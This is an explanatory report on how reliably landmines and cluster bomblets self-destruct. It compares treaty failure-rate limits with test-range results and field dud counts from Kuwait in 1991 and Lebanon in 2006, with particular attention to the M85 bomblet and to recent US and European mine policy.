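The eight-gram rule made little difference to most members. Human Rights Watch pointed out in 2007 that all but ten of the 88 had stricter obligations under the Mine Ban Treaty. The rule therefore has to be judged mainly by its effect on the other ten, which included China, India, Pakistan, Russia and the United States.

These countries seem to have met the detectability requirement for new mines. The United States allows its forces to acquire and use only detectable mines. India says that it has made no undetectable mines since January 1997, and Pakistan says the same of its hand-laid blast mines. These are the governments' own claims, but a false one would be risky because the annex also requires mines produced since the protocol entered into force to carry the country of origin, the month and year of production and a lot number. A deminer who dug up a recent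 mine with too little metal could therefore show which country made it and when. Such markings have already proved useful with anti-vehicle mines. In 2011 Human Rights Watch and the New York Times identified Chinese-made ones in Libya that carried 2009 production dates.

The evidence on old mines is much weaker. Landmine Monitor's profiles of China, Pakistan and Russia mention no undetectable anti-personnel mines laid by these states after the deadline. This is only modest reassurance, because China and Pakistan say they have laid few or no mines since then, and researchers often identify mines from photographs, which do not show how a detector would respond. Researchers also have poor access to some places. Mine Action Review's *Clearing the Mines 2025* (2025) lists the extent of Russia's mined areas and the number of mines it cleared in 2023 and 2024 as unknown.

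Some important states have not joined the protocol. In 2007 Human Rights Watch knew of only two governments that had laid anti-personnel mines that year, Russia and Myanmar. Myanmar, which has copied the M14, has never joined. Egypt and Vietnam, which have stocks of anti-personnel mines, have not joined either.

The rule has recently become more important in Europe because five states, including Finland and Poland, have left the Mine Ban Treaty. All five were still parties to the amended protocol in November 2025, so any anti-personnel mine they lay must now give the eight-gram signal, and they can no longer defer the requirement.

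## Landmines that must destroy themselves

The eight-gram rule makes a mine easier to find, but someone still has to search the field and dig. The amended mines protocol also requires some mines to destroy themselves so that the ground becomes safer without a deminer. A self-destruct mechanism is much harder to add than a glued-on washer because it has to survive a fall from an aircraft and then work on time, days later, wherever the mine lands.

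The requirement mainly concerns scatterable mines, which aircraft, artillery or rockets deliver in large numbers. The Congressional Research Service's *Landmines*, a briefing for the US Congress last updated in 1998, describes how American forces developed air-dropped mines during the Vietnam War. Later models let a commander lay a minefield during an attack, far ahead of his own troops. The mines lie on the surface, and their exact positions are random.

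### From launch to dead battery

American scatterable mines all go through much the same sequence. *Military Operations* (2002), a study by Congress's auditor, the General Accounting Office (GAO), reproduces an Army field manual's description of it.

1. The mine receives two signals as it leaves its dispenser. One is physical, such as spin or acceleration, and the other is electronic.
2. The electronic signal starts the self-destruct clock. Most systems offer a choice of 4 hours, 48 hours or 15 days.
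3. A short delay gives the mine time to come to rest and the aircraft or vehicle time to get away.
4. The mine runs a test of its own circuits. About one in 200 fails the test and blows up at once.
5. The mine is now live. It stays live until a target sets it off or its time runs out. It should explode after 80% to 100% of the set time, so a 4-hour mine can go off from 3 hours 12 minutes and a 15-day mine from day 12.
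6. If the mine does not explode, its battery runs down within 120 days. Without current the fuze cannot fire.

The last step is the most dependable because it needs no moving part or timer. Some of the duds are mines whose batteries failed early, which leaves them unable to blow themselves up or to fire at a passing vehicle.

The manual is inconsistent about how reliably the mines self-destruct. It states the principle that no mines should remain once the set time has passed, but then says that 2% to 5% fail to self-destruct as intended. Bomb disposal teams don't rely on the principle. According to a Pentagon expert, they leave Gator mines, the main air-dropped type, alone for 22 days, about one and a half times the longest setting, and then normally blow them up from a distance.

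### The two limits

Under the protocol's Technical Annex, at most 10% of the activated anti-personnel mines that an army scatters may fail to self-destruct within 30 days, and at most one in 1,000 may still work after 120 days. If 10% do fail to self-destruct, meeting the second limit depends on the batteries running down in about 99% of those mines.

Both limits apply only to "activated" mines, so a mine that hits the ground and never arms does not count as a failure, even though deminers have to treat it as dangerous.

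The annex gives no figures for anti-tank mines, and the protocol requires scattered ones to have a self-destruction or self-neutralization mechanism only "to the extent feasible". Hand-laid anti-personnel mines must also meet both limits unless the army keeps them inside an area it has marked, fenced and guarded. States could defer these requirements until December 2007, as they could with the detectability rule.

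The United States could easily accept the limits. The Pentagon told GAO that every American self-destructing mine since 1970 had used the same basic design, and that the mechanism failed only once in 10,000 times, which is a thousandth of the failure rate the annex allows.

### The duds in Kuwait

American forces made their largest combat use of these mines in the 1991 Gulf War. They took about 2.2 million landmines of all types to the region and reported using 117,634, all of them self-destructing, including 116,770 Gator mines. At the claimed failure rate, about 12 of the mines used should have failed to destroy themselves.

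After the war Kuwait divided the battlefield into seven sectors and hired contractors to clear them. An American firm, Conventional Munitions Systems (CMS), cleared a sector of about 3,100 square kilometres around Al Jaber airbase. It employed more than 500 people, about 150 of them retired US military bomb disposal experts. In 1993 the firm reported to the US Army that it had found 1,977 unexploded American scatterable mines.

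| Mine | Reported used in the war | Duds found in one sector | Duds as a share of those used |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gator, anti-tank | 89,235 | 205 | 0.2% |
| Gator, anti-personnel | 27,535 | 841 | 3.1% |
| RAAM, anti-tank | 432 | 746 | More than 100% |
| ADAM, anti-personnel | 432 | 185 | 43% |
| All | 117,634 | 1,977 | 1.7% |

The Department of Defense objected to GAO's use of these figures, arguing that CMS had misidentified munitions and confused their names. Its best evidence concerned the RAAM, a mine fired from howitzers. CMS reported 746 RAAM duds, but American forces had fired only 432 of the mines. CMS had also listed them as M75s, which the Pentagon says nobody used in the war.

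This is a good objection to the RAAM figure, which cannot be right if the Pentagon's records are complete. However, the Army told GAO that it was unsure whether it had laid two further minefields of an unknown type, so the records may be incomplete. The figure for the ADAM, the anti-personnel mine that Marines fired alongside the RAAM, also looks doubtful, since a 43% dud rate is far above anything in the tests.

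GAO had reasons to trust the rest of the count. Kuwait paid CMS for the area it cleared, not for each item it found, so the firm gained nothing by inflating its numbers. The Pentagon's project manager for mines visited the work in 1992 and thought the firm's methods and record-keeping were thorough. Army analysts later used the same data to estimate the cost of putting self-destruct fuzes on other munitions. The Pentagon also offered no count of its own.

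The fairest count therefore leaves out the artillery mines and uses only the Gators. CMS found 1,046 of them, about 0.9% of the 116,770 dropped. That is about 90 times the number that the Pentagon's failure rate predicts, but far below the annex's 10% limit. The rate for anti-personnel Gators, the only ones that the annex's limits would cover, was 3.1%, also far below 10%. On these figures the mines would have met the limit, although CCW members did not agree it until 1996, and the amended protocol was still before the US Senate in August 1998.

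The true share could be higher, because CMS searched one sector while the 116,770 mines fell across Kuwait and Iraq. Aircraft dropped many of them at suspected Scud missile sites in Iraq, where nobody published a count. If fewer than about 8,400 of the anti-personnel Gators landed in the CMS sector, more than 10% of them became duds, but the available records do not show how many fell there. Blowing sand also buried some mines, which deminers could have missed.

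### Duds and live mines

Some duds cannot explode. After the war the Army tested 564 mines from the Volcano, a dispenser that soldiers mount on a truck or helicopter. The failures included 25 duds, but 24 of these had never armed, so only one could have exploded.

Something similar may have happened in Kuwait. In tests of the Gator, about 5% of the anti-personnel mines and 3% of the anti-tank mines that survived the landing did not arm. Those rates would have left about 4,000 unarmed Gators across the war zone. That is more than enough to account for the 1,046 in the CMS sector even if every self-destruct mechanism worked, and the annex would not count any of the unarmed mines.

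This explanation does not fit the mixture of duds, though. Each bomb held about three times as many anti-tank mines as anti-personnel mines, so most of the unarmed duds should have been anti-tank mines. CMS found four times as many anti-personnel mines as anti-tank mines. Something else made the anti-personnel mines fail more often, or somebody had removed many of the anti-tank mines before CMS arrived.

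Former CMS staff, most of them retired military bomb disposal specialists, told GAO that the duds had not self-destructed as designed and that they had treated every dud as hazardous. That was sensible, but it meant nobody recorded how many were armed, so CMS's figures cannot show whether the mines met the one-in-1,000 limit.

The most worrying evidence comes from the same people, who believed they had seen Gator duds explode with no apparent cause more than a year after the war, long after the batteries should have died. They suspected the desert heat. A dead battery stops the fuze from working as designed, but it does not make the explosive or the detonator harmless. The annex covers only whether a mine still "functions as a mine", so such an explosion might not count as a breach.

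The Pentagon based its claim of one failure in 10,000 on proving-ground tests of nearly 67,000 mines over 14 years, none of which was still live at the end. Field manuals warn that the mines become less reliable on sand, snow, slopes, vegetation and hard surfaces. An Army study in 2000, however, found that more than 7% of RAAM mines with short-duration fuzes were duds, and more than 10% of those with long-duration fuzes. The 10% limit does not apply to the RAAM because it is an anti-tank mine.

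According to one Army report, the Air Force flew more than 35 Gator missions without reporting or recording them, and American ground units later drove through minefields that nobody had told them about. Some commanders were reluctant to use mines where their own forces might have to pass. The services attributed none of their casualties to American mines, but the records of 142 casualties are too vague to rule them out as a cause. GAO did not study civilian casualties.

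### Scatterable mines in Ukraine

Both limits bind Russia and Ukraine, whose deferral periods ended long before the present war. ABC News reports that Landmine Monitor's 2026 edition found widespread Russian use of mines and some use by Ukraine. It also found new use of anti-personnel mines by the governments of Myanmar, North Korea and Iran, none of which has joined the protocol.

The best-known scatterable mine of the war is the Soviet-designed PFM-1, a palm-sized plastic mine with a wing that slows its fall. Soviet factories made two versions. The original has no self-destruct mechanism and can stay live for years, while the PFM-1S is designed to blow itself up within about 40 hours. Both have a hydraulic fuze with no battery to run down, so even the PFM-1S seems to lack the backup that the annex requires. An army that scattered the PFM-1S would probably break the rule even if every mine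 exploded on time.

Human Rights Watch reported in January 2023 that Ukrainian forces had apparently fired rockets that scattered PFM mines in and around Izium, a city in eastern Ukraine, while Russia occupied it. In 2022 the group had identified a newer Russian mine, the POM-3, in the Kharkiv region. The POM-3 senses the vibration of footsteps and has an electronic fuze and a self-destruct timer, so its design is closer to what the annex requires.

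No count like the one from Kuwait seems to exist for either mine, and one would be harder to make. A deminer needs to know roughly when a mine landed to say that it has failed to self-destruct, and this is often impossible on a front where both sides keep scattering new ones. The armies that know the dates do not publish them.

Ukraine also has American mines. Abramson (2026) writes in *Countries Leave Mine Ban Treaty* that the Biden administration promised it anti-personnel mines in November and December 2024, and that it is unclear whether the Trump administration has continued the deliveries. American forces themselves had been allowed only self-destructing and self-deactivating mines since 2011, according to Just Security, an online law journal, so Ukraine probably received this kind. The mines were probably old, since the United States last produced anti-personnel mines in 1997.

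### American policy and the mines in Iran

American policy on where and when to use mines has changed with almost every president. Landmine Monitor's *United States* reports that the Clinton administration aimed to join the Mine Ban Treaty by 2006, the Bush administration dropped that aim, the Obama administration limited the use of mines outside Korea, and the first Trump administration lifted that limit in 2020. The Biden administration restored it in 2022.

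The United States kept its preference for self-destructing mines through all of these changes. In 1990 it had more than six million of the older M14 and M16 anti-personnel mines, which stay live until something sets them off. By 2002 it had a little over one million. When the policy changed in 2020, the Department of Defense said that every mine in its operational stock had the safety features. It also put the chance that an American mine would still be active after its set period at 6 in a million. That is about 170 times lower than the protocol allows, and a test of 67,000 mines is too small to confirm a rate that low.

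The current rules date from 2 December 2025. The Department of War (2025), as the Pentagon now calls itself, cancelled the Biden policy and issued interim guidance:

- Every mine, whether scattered or hand-laid, must be designed to self-destruct within 30 days and must have a backup self-deactivation feature.
- There are no geographic limits.
- Regional commanders can approve the use of mines themselves and inform the defence secretary afterwards.
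- The services must keep testing their stocks, with particular attention to self-destruction and self-deactivation.

This is stricter than the protocol in one respect, because it covers anti-tank mines and hand-laid mines inside a fence. But it sets no failure rate for them, and the services do not have to publish the test results. The interim rules apply until Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, signs a new policy, which officials were supposed to recommend within 90 days. In April 2026, a month after that deadline, Human Rights Watch was still asking him to clarify the policy in its *Letter to Secretary Hegseth on US Landmines in Iran* (2026).

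The letter followed reports that American aircraft had dropped mines near Shiraz in southern Iran. CBS News reported in March that three weapons experts consulted by the research group Bellingcat had identified the objects in photographs as anti-tank Gators. Iranian state television reported that several people had died. US Central Command declined to comment, but a week later it released photographs of F-16s carrying bombs that The Aviationist's *U.S. F-16 Shown with Mine-Dispensing Cluster Bombs* (2026) identified as mine dispensers.

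The photographs from Shiraz do not show that the safeguard failed. A Gator on its longest setting can stay live for 15 days, and the pictures appeared too early to show whether a mine's timer was still running or had stopped. The countdown itself endangers people nearby. Richard Weir of Human Rights Watch told CBS that such a mine could explode beside someone unaware of it.

The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) found no sign of anti-personnel mines in the pictures, although the dispensers often carry both anti-personnel and anti-tank mines. If the bombs held only anti-tank mines, the protocol's 10% and one-in-1,000 limits did not apply to them.

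The Army is also changing how it lays mines. *US Army tests autonomous mass mine-laying* (Sampson, 2026) describes a driverless truck fitted with the Volcano dispenser, which can spread up to 960 mines over about 13 hectares. In Michigan in May 2026, soldiers fired inert canisters from the truck by remote control, and the truck then laid two minefields on its own. It automatically records their locations on the Army's shared map, which would have kept units in 1991 from driving into minefields they had not heard about. But the dispenser is decades old, and a better map doesn't make the mines more reliable.

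### The states that left the Mine Ban Treaty

The self-destruct rule matters again for the five European states that have left the Mine Ban Treaty, which bans even anti-personnel mines that destroy themselves. They gave notice between late June and August 2025, and each withdrawal took effect six months later. Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania had left by the end of December, and Finland and Poland left early in 2026.

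The remaining members met in Geneva that December. Abramson reports that they expressed "regret" over the withdrawals. New Zealand, speaking also for Brazil, Colombia, Mexico and Panama, thought this too weak. The members also rejected Ukraine's attempt to suspend the treaty, which does not let a country withdraw during a war either.

Finland, Lithuania and Poland plan to start producing mines. As parties to the amended protocol, they will have to meet both limits for any anti-personnel mines they scatter. But they want mines mainly to defend their borders with Russia and Belarus. Mines that destroy themselves within 30 days are a poor choice for a border that an army expects to guard for years, because soldiers would have to replace the whole minefield every month. The protocol does not require a self-destruct mechanism in hand-laid mines that are fenced, guarded and marked with warning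 signs. Many of the new mines may therefore stay live until somebody removes them.

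## The M85 bomblet: how failure rates were measured

A bomblet's back-up self-destruct mechanism has only seconds to work, compared with hours or days for a scattered mine's, and it must work after a gun has fired the bomblet inside a spinning shell. Israel Military Industries (IMI), a state-owned arms maker, developed the M85 bomblet with such a back-up because American bomblets left too many duds. By 2002 IMI had made more than 60 million M85s, according to Human Rights Watch's *Israel and Cluster Munitions*, and many military experts considered the M85 one of the most reliable bomblets. Governments that wanted to keep cluster munitions cited it as evidence that engineers could solve the dud problem.

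Researchers rarely have both detailed test results and a careful wartime count for the same weapon, but they have both for the M85. The count of American mines in Kuwait gave no firm failure rate because nobody knew how many mines had landed in the sector that deminers searched. But a shell that carries M85s holds a fixed number and leaves large pieces on the ground, so investigators can estimate how many bomblets fell on a field.

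*M85* (King, Dullum and Østern, 2007) compared the tests with the field count. King is a former British Army bomb disposal officer, Dullum was chief scientist at Norway's defence research institute, and Østern worked for Norwegian People's Aid, a charity that clears mines. The Norwegian government paid for the study while it was leading an effort to ban cluster munitions, so it already had a position on these weapons. But Norway's own army stocked M85s and had long believed that they rarely failed.

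### How the fuze works

The M85 is 42 mm wide and weighs 292 grams. It contains a copper cone, which the explosion turns into a jet that can pierce about 10 cm of armour, and a steel casing that breaks into fragments. The type of artillery shell that Israel used in Lebanon carries 49 of them. Each bomblet has to go through this sequence:

1. A time fuze in the shell's nose fires 400 to 600 metres above the ground. A small charge pushes the bomblets out of the back, still spinning.
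2. The spin throws a locking pin outwards. A ribbon on top of the bomblet unfurls, drags in the air and unscrews the firing pin.
3. A slide that carries the detonator can now move sideways, until the detonator sits between the firing pin and the main charge. The bomblet is armed.
4. As the slide moves, a small hammer swings round and lights a slow-burning powder that lasts 15 seconds. This is the self-destruct mechanism.
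5. The bomblet lands, and the firing pin drops onto the detonator. If nothing happens, the burning powder should set off the detonator five to seven seconds later.

The back-up therefore covers only failures in the last step. If the ribbon tears off or the slide jams, the hammer never lights the powder properly, and the bomblet lands with neither mechanism working. The two mechanisms also share a detonator, so a faulty detonator disables both. King and colleagues counted at least 20 things that can go wrong before the bomblet is armed.

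Many of these failures happen as the bomblets leave the shell. The bomblets are stacked, with the fuze of one inside the hollow base of the next. The shell's spin can lever them apart so roughly that the edge of one crushes the slot in which its neighbour's slide moves. Other bomblets collide, or explode in the air and damage those around them. The Norwegian testers typically saw one or two bomblets per shell explode in the air.

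A back-up doesn't have to depend on the main fuze in this way. *Pyrotechnic Self Destruct Fuze*, a presentation by the American manufacturer L-3 BTFP, advertises a self-destruct function that works independently of the primary mode, with or without spin. This is the supplier's claim, not a test result, but it suggests that the M85's weakness came partly from its design.

### The test firings

Armies usually measure a bomblet's failure rate by firing a sample of shells on a range, and the result can depend heavily on the conditions. GAO's *Operation Desert Storm* (1993) reports that the US Army's tests of the M77, a rocket-delivered bomblet without a self-destruct mechanism, gave failure rates from 2% to 23%. The rockets with the highest rate had been cooled to about −32°C. A full launcher fires 12 rockets with 7,728 bomblets, so these rates would leave between about 150 and nearly 1,800 duds.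 The Army kept no data on how many failed in the Gulf War.

British forces fired 102,802 M85s in southern Iraq in 2003, and their commanders assumed a failure rate of 0.74%. According to a British defence ministry letter quoted by Human Rights Watch, acceptance tests on the first three production lots produced the same figure. In September 2005 British testers fired a larger sample of the army's shells at Hjerkinn, a range in the Norwegian mountains, and the failure rate was three times as high.

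| Test | Bomblets | Duds | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| British acceptance tests | 2,940 | 22 | 0.74% |
| British shells at Hjerkinn, 2005 | 8,575 | 197 | 2.3% |
| Both British tests pooled | 11,515 | 219 | 1.9% |
| Norwegian shells, 2006, smaller propellant charge | 6,272 | 58 | 0.92% |
| Norwegian shells, 2006, larger propellant charge | 3,136 | 46 | 1.47% |
| Norwegian shells, 2006, total | 9,408 | 104 | 1.11% |

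The ministry then pooled its two results and quoted 1.9%, although the two tests did not measure the same thing. At a failure rate of 0.74%, the firing at Hjerkinn should have produced about 63 duds, but it produced 197, a gap too large to be chance. The shells or the way the crews fired them must have differed, so the pooled figure does not represent the failure rate in either test.

Norway had a national limit of 1% on failure rates and had believed for years that its M85s met it. When a test of the Norwegian stock showed a failure rate of 2.04%, the defence minister ordered a bigger test. In autumn 2006, gun crews fired 192 shells at Hjerkinn from 17 and 21 km away. The overall failure rate was 1.11%, just above the limit, and the government extended its existing moratorium on its cluster munitions.

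Even that average depends on the mix of propellant charges the testers chose. The failure rate rose from 0.92% with the smaller charge to 1.47% with the larger one, which makes the shell spin faster and puts more strain on the fuzes. The crews fired two-thirds of the bomblets with the smaller charge, and an equal split would have given an average of about 1.2%. Britain, Israel, Germany and Switzerland have guns with longer barrels that can take a still larger charge, so their failure rates could be higher than those in the Norwegian test.

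### How many bomblets a test needs

A test without a single dud does not show that a bomblet never fails. If the true failure rate is *p*, the chance of firing *n* bomblets without a dud is (1 − *p*)^*n*. Statisticians usually accept a 5% risk of being misled, so they look for the failure rate that would still produce a clean test 5% of the time:

(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) ≈ −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is almost exactly −*p*, so *p* ≈ 3/*n*. Under this "rule of three", a tester who sees no failures in *n* trials can say with 95% confidence that the true failure rate is below 3/*n*.

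To show a failure rate below 1%, a tester needs to test about 300 bomblets without a dud. King and colleagues give the exact number as 299, or 2,995 for a rate below 0.1%. The Pentagon tested nearly 67,000 mines and none stayed live, so the same calculation puts the upper limit on their failure rate at about 45 in a million.

Each dud raises the number of bomblets a tester needs. To show with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 1%, a tester needs 473 bomblets if one is a dud and 773 if three are. These numbers hold only if the tester sets the sample size beforehand. A tester who keeps firing until the results are good enough has more than a 5% chance of passing a design that exceeds the limit.

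By this standard, neither of the M85 results below 1% proves that the failure rate was below 1%. The British acceptance tests produced 22 duds from 2,940 bomblets, and the limit for a test of that size is about 20. The Norwegian firing with the smaller charge produced 58, and its limit was about 49. The evidence is weaker still because bomblets in the same shell tend to fail together, since they share the same spin and years of storage. The 2,940 British bomblets came from only 60 shells.

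A larger sample reduces only the error that comes from chance. If Norway had fired 100,000 bomblets at the same gravel field in the same calm weather, it would have measured the failure rate very precisely for those conditions, but not for other ground or weather.

### Counting duds in Lebanon

British use of the M85 in Iraq gave an early hint that it failed more often in war than in tests. Knut Furunes, a Norwegian bomb disposal expert who worked there, told King and colleagues that he normally found two or three duds per shell and sometimes four. That is a failure rate of 4% to 8%, which would mean 4,000 to 8,000 duds rather than the 760 or so implied by the British assumption. But nobody recorded the duds systematically. *Out of Balance*, a report by the British campaign group Landmine Action, accused the government of failing to make reasonable efforts to understand the foreseeable effects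 of its cluster munitions.

Israel fired M85s into southern Lebanon during its 34-day war with Hezbollah in 2006. Its army did not release how many it had fired or where, so the investigators had to work out from debris how many bomblets had fallen on each site. When a shell opens, its empty steel body flies on and digs a crater beyond the bomblets. The heavy base unit drops among or behind them, and the aluminium plate that pushed them out usually lands further ahead. By plotting these pieces, the investigators could estimate how many shells had opened over a field, then multiply by 49, the number of bomblets in each shell. They also looked for ribbons and the marks of explosions, and questioned landowners and goatherds.

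King and colleagues confirmed 19 sites where M85s had landed and studied six in detail. At four of them, specially trained deminers searched the surface and then the soil to a depth of 20 cm. The evidence at three sites was good enough to calculate a failure rate.

At a stony site east of the village of Aytarun, the team found seven duds. The Lebanese army had already destroyed 11 whose positions it could show, and another had exploded and killed a goat. Four base units lay nearby, so these 19 duds came from at most four shells carrying 196 bomblets, a failure rate of at least 9.6%. The true rate was probably higher, because one base unit may have come from a shell that opened outside the site, and the army also reported three duds that the team could not verify.

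In olive groves south-east of the same village, three shells with 147 bomblets had left 17 duds, a failure rate of 11.5%. A fourth shell had buried itself without opening. If one of the duds came from that shell, the rate would be 10.9%.

The third result, 12.2%, comes from a steep valley at Bafliyah. A single shell there had left six duds from 49 bomblets, about 150 metres from the remains of three other shells.

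Together these sites had 42 duds from 392 bomblets, or 10.7%. A failure rate of 1% would have produced about four duds. Eight shells are a small sample, but the gap is too large to explain by chance, and the three sites had similar results.

The sites came from clearance organisations' lists of places where people had reported unexploded bomblets, so a field where every M85 had worked would never have appeared. This makes the failure rate look too high. If each bomblet fails independently at a true rate of 1%, about 61% of 49-bomblet shells would leave no duds (0.99^49 ≈ 0.61), and the rest would show an average failure rate of about 2.6%. For sites hit by four shells, the average among those with duds would be only about 1.2%, so this selection can't make a true rate of 1% look like 10%.

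If some batches were much worse than others, the worst would attract the most reports, which could skew the sample towards high failure rates. The clearance organisation Mines Advisory Group estimated a rate of only 1.5% to 3% at another M85 site after a quick visit, but expected a full search to find more unexploded bomblets. King and colleagues did not claim to have measured an average for the whole war, and their figures are not enough to calculate one.

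The opposite bias comes from excluding shells that hit the ground unopened or opened too low. They were left out because the aim was to measure the bomblet, and these failures were the fault of the shell or its crew. At Bafliyah, the three excluded shells left 43 duds from 147 bomblets. Including them would have raised the site's failure rate from 12.2% to 25%, which is the relevant figure for somebody who farms that valley.

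Human Rights Watch reports that the UN-backed mine action centre in southern Lebanon also put the M85's failure rate at 10% or more, although the centre relied partly on the same research.

### Why a test range flatters the result

The range at Hjerkinn is a gently sloping, treeless field of sand and gravel. Hard ground stops a bomblet abruptly, which makes the firing pin drop, while mud, snow or thick grass cushions the landing. American engineers told GAO that an M77 also has to strike at between about 65 and 90 degrees to explode. About a fifth of the duds they analysed had landed at the wrong angle, which they blamed on gusts of wind and uneven terrain. The testers at Hjerkinn stopped for a day when the wind rose above 20 knots, because the noise disturbed the microphones that recorded the explosions.

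The back-up self-destruct mechanism is also rarely needed on hard ground. The sensors at Hjerkinn could distinguish explosions on impact from those a few seconds later. Of 9,304 explosions in 2006, the mechanism caused 26. Another nine bomblets were armed but did not explode, so the mechanism was needed only 35 times, and it worked in 74% of those cases. With so few trials, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 60% to 85%. In its letter, the British ministry had put the rate at 97%, citing the manufacturer's own trials.

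Without the self-destruct mechanism, the test would have produced 130 duds instead of 104, a failure rate of 1.38% instead of 1.11%. The low failure rate therefore came mostly from the impact fuze, which failed in only about 0.4% of the armed bomblets. Suppose the same guns fired the same bomblets onto soft ground, where the impact fuze failed in 10% of the armed bomblets and the self-destruct mechanism still worked in 74% of those cases. The overall failure rate would be about 3.6%, more than three times the test result.

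But ground conditions cannot explain the whole gap in failure rates between Norway and Lebanon. About half of the Lebanese duds from shells that had opened normally were unarmed, so roughly 5% of the bomblets had failed before they landed, compared with 1% in Norway. Israeli gunners may have used a larger charge, but nobody outside the Israeli army knows which one they used. The Israeli bomblets dated from 1990 and were six or seven years older than the Norwegian ones, but King and colleagues doubt that this made much difference to well-kept ammunition.

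The authors also describe conditions in Lebanon as favourable. Professional soldiers fired from their own territory, under little stress, at mostly hard and lightly vegetated ground. Old bomblets fired into mud by tired crews would probably fail more often.

Armies could test in more realistic conditions, but this would be expensive and dangerous, because somebody would have to find every dud afterwards in the snow or undergrowth. In 1999 Norwegian testers planted spruce trees on the range and found no effect, but spruces are very different from the olive trees of southern Lebanon, in which many bomblets caught by their ribbons. Leon Springer, who headed the US Army's fuze management office, told a meeting of experts in 2007 that tests cannot economically cover every condition and that no test can adequately replace actual ageing.

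### Counting only the armed duds

Some manufacturers and governments quote a hazardous dud rate, which counts only duds judged to be armed. In the M85, that means the slide has moved fully across. In an example from Norwegian People's Aid's *"Dangerous dud rate" is misleading*, testers fire 5,000 bomblets and find 350 duds, 35 of them armed, so the failure rate is 7% but the hazardous dud rate is 0.7%. KDI's *M234 / M235 / M236 Self-Destruct Fuzes* reproduces a US Army requirement for a rocket bomblet fuze, which allowed less than 1% hazardous duds and less than 5% unexploded bomblets in total.

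IMI quoted a hazardous dud rate of 0.06% for the M85. In a 2007 letter to an Australian Senate committee, it compared this with rates of 20% to 40% that the United Nations had reported for American bomblets. As King and colleagues point out, the American figures were evidently overall failure rates, so the comparison made the M85 look far better than it was.

To support IMI's hazardous dud rate of 0.06% with 95% confidence, a test would need almost 5,000 bomblets without one armed dud, or 10,000 with at most one. The Norwegian test of 2006 left nine armed duds among 9,408 bomblets, a rate of about 0.1%. At IMI's rate, five or six would be expected, so the difference could be due to chance. The hazardous dud rate in Lebanon was around 5%, more than 80 times IMI's figure, which is too large a difference to be due to chance.

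The distinction has some basis. In an armed dud the detonator is already in line with the firing pin, so these duds are the main concern for soldiers who cross the ground soon after a strike. IMI also said that a safety mechanism prevented people from accidentally arming a dud by hand.

Norway's defence research institute set out to show that unarmed duds were safe. Its staff put 133 of them from the 2006 firings in cement mixers, which ran for up to 30 minutes to imitate rough handling and transport. Thirty-two of the duds (24%) exploded, and each destroyed a mixer. The explosions involved 18 of the 93 M85s and 14 of the 40 duds of a German type.

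Half an hour in a cement mixer is harsher than most things that happen to a dud, so 24% is not the risk to a child who picks one up. When the staff ran a gentler test, dropping duds 12 metres onto a steel floor, only 2.4% of the M85s exploded. But the mixer test refutes the claim that unarmed duds are harmless, the reason given for leaving them out of the count. Tests on bomblets without explosive showed that one light hammer blow could be enough to arm an M85.

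### The case for self-destructing bomblets

Manufacturers argued that duds were already a serious problem and that a better fuze was the practical answer. Hiebel and Glickman (2004) made this case for IMI and its American partner ATK in *Self Destruct Fuze for M864 Projectiles / MLRS Rockets*. They cited published estimates that the existing American fuze failed 4% of the time, and calculated that even a 2% rate would have left about 170,000 duds after the Gulf War. ATK then developed a fuze based on the M85's for American bomblets. According to Hiebel (2007), in *XM242 Pyrotechnic Self Destruct Fuze (p-SDF) For 155mm M864E2 Recap*, the aim was to leave less than 1% unexploded, in line with Pentagon policy.

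After the Gulf War, an American officer responsible for artillery told GAO that bomblets destroy targets quickly and save the lives of the soldiers who use them. IMI told the Australian senators that bomblets with extremely low failure rates were legitimate weapons that armies could use responsibly. The committee concluded in the Parliament of Australia's *Chapter 5* that a bill to ban cluster munitions defined them too broadly and did not take proper account of technical advances. Campaigners replied that better fuzes could solve only part of the problem.

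The field evidence partly supports the manufacturers. King and colleagues accept that the M85 failed significantly less often in Lebanon than the American bomblets did. The mine action centre considered 25% a realistic failure rate for all the bomblets Israel fired there, which may have numbered four million. Four million bomblets would leave a million duds at that rate and 400,000 at 10%.

It is harder to say how much of this improvement came from the self-destruct mechanism, because a count of duds doesn't show how often the mechanism worked. If it worked 74% of the time in Lebanon, as it did in Norway, the impact fuze must have failed in about a fifth of the armed bomblets to leave so many armed duds. Without the mechanism, the failure rate would then have been about 25%, so the mechanism would have prevented more than half of the duds. If it worked less often in Lebanon, it prevented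 fewer. Israel also fired an almost identical bomblet without the mechanism, which would have made a good comparison. King and colleagues identified 11 sites where it had landed but calculated failure rates only for the M85.

Human Rights Watch argued that the M85's low advertised failure rate "lulled" British forces in Iraq into taking less care with the bomblet in populated areas. Even a 1% failure rate would leave 40,000 duds if four million bomblets were used.

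Israel accepted the manufacturers' conclusion. According to Ynetnews, Israeli officials said in 2008 that the army had begun switching to the M85, which IMI still claimed had a failure rate below 1%. The negotiators of the Convention on Cluster Munitions did not accept a self-destruct mechanism as sufficient on its own, but the argument returned in 2024, when Lithuania gave notice that it was leaving the convention and referred to new munitions with "enhanced safety mechanisms and self-destruct features". Østern (2025), in *M85 study revisited*, replies that no such improved munitions exist.

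Israel has since developed the M999, a shell with far fewer bomblets. The Open Source Munitions Portal (2025) identifies remnants of one and says that the shell reportedly carries nine. Arms experts verified pictures of M999 remnants for the Guardian in November 2025. Even if 10% of its bomblets failed, each M999 would leave about one dud on average, compared with about five from a shell full of M85s at the same rate. There seems to be no field count of M999 duds comparable to the M85 count in Lebanon.

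## Attempts to limit cluster munitions by failure rate

By 2007, when investigators published their count of M85 duds in Lebanon, the United States had been trying for six years to make its own bomblets fail less than 1% of the time. It later supported a CCW protocol with the same limit. Most of its NATO allies joined a treaty that bans nearly all cluster munitions and sets no maximum failure rate.

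### The American 1% policy

In January 2001 William Cohen, the US defense secretary, told the armed services that at least 99% of the bomblets in new cluster munitions should explode as intended. The goal covered types that entered full production from late 2004, but not bomblets the services already owned. According to Landmine Monitor's US profile, a type that missed the goal could still go ahead with a waiver.

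Older bomblets were most of the problem because they made up most of the stockpile. In 2004 the Pentagon reported having 5.5 million cluster munitions, which held about 728 million bomblets. Two old designs, the M483A1 artillery shell and the M26 rocket, held 87% of those bomblets.

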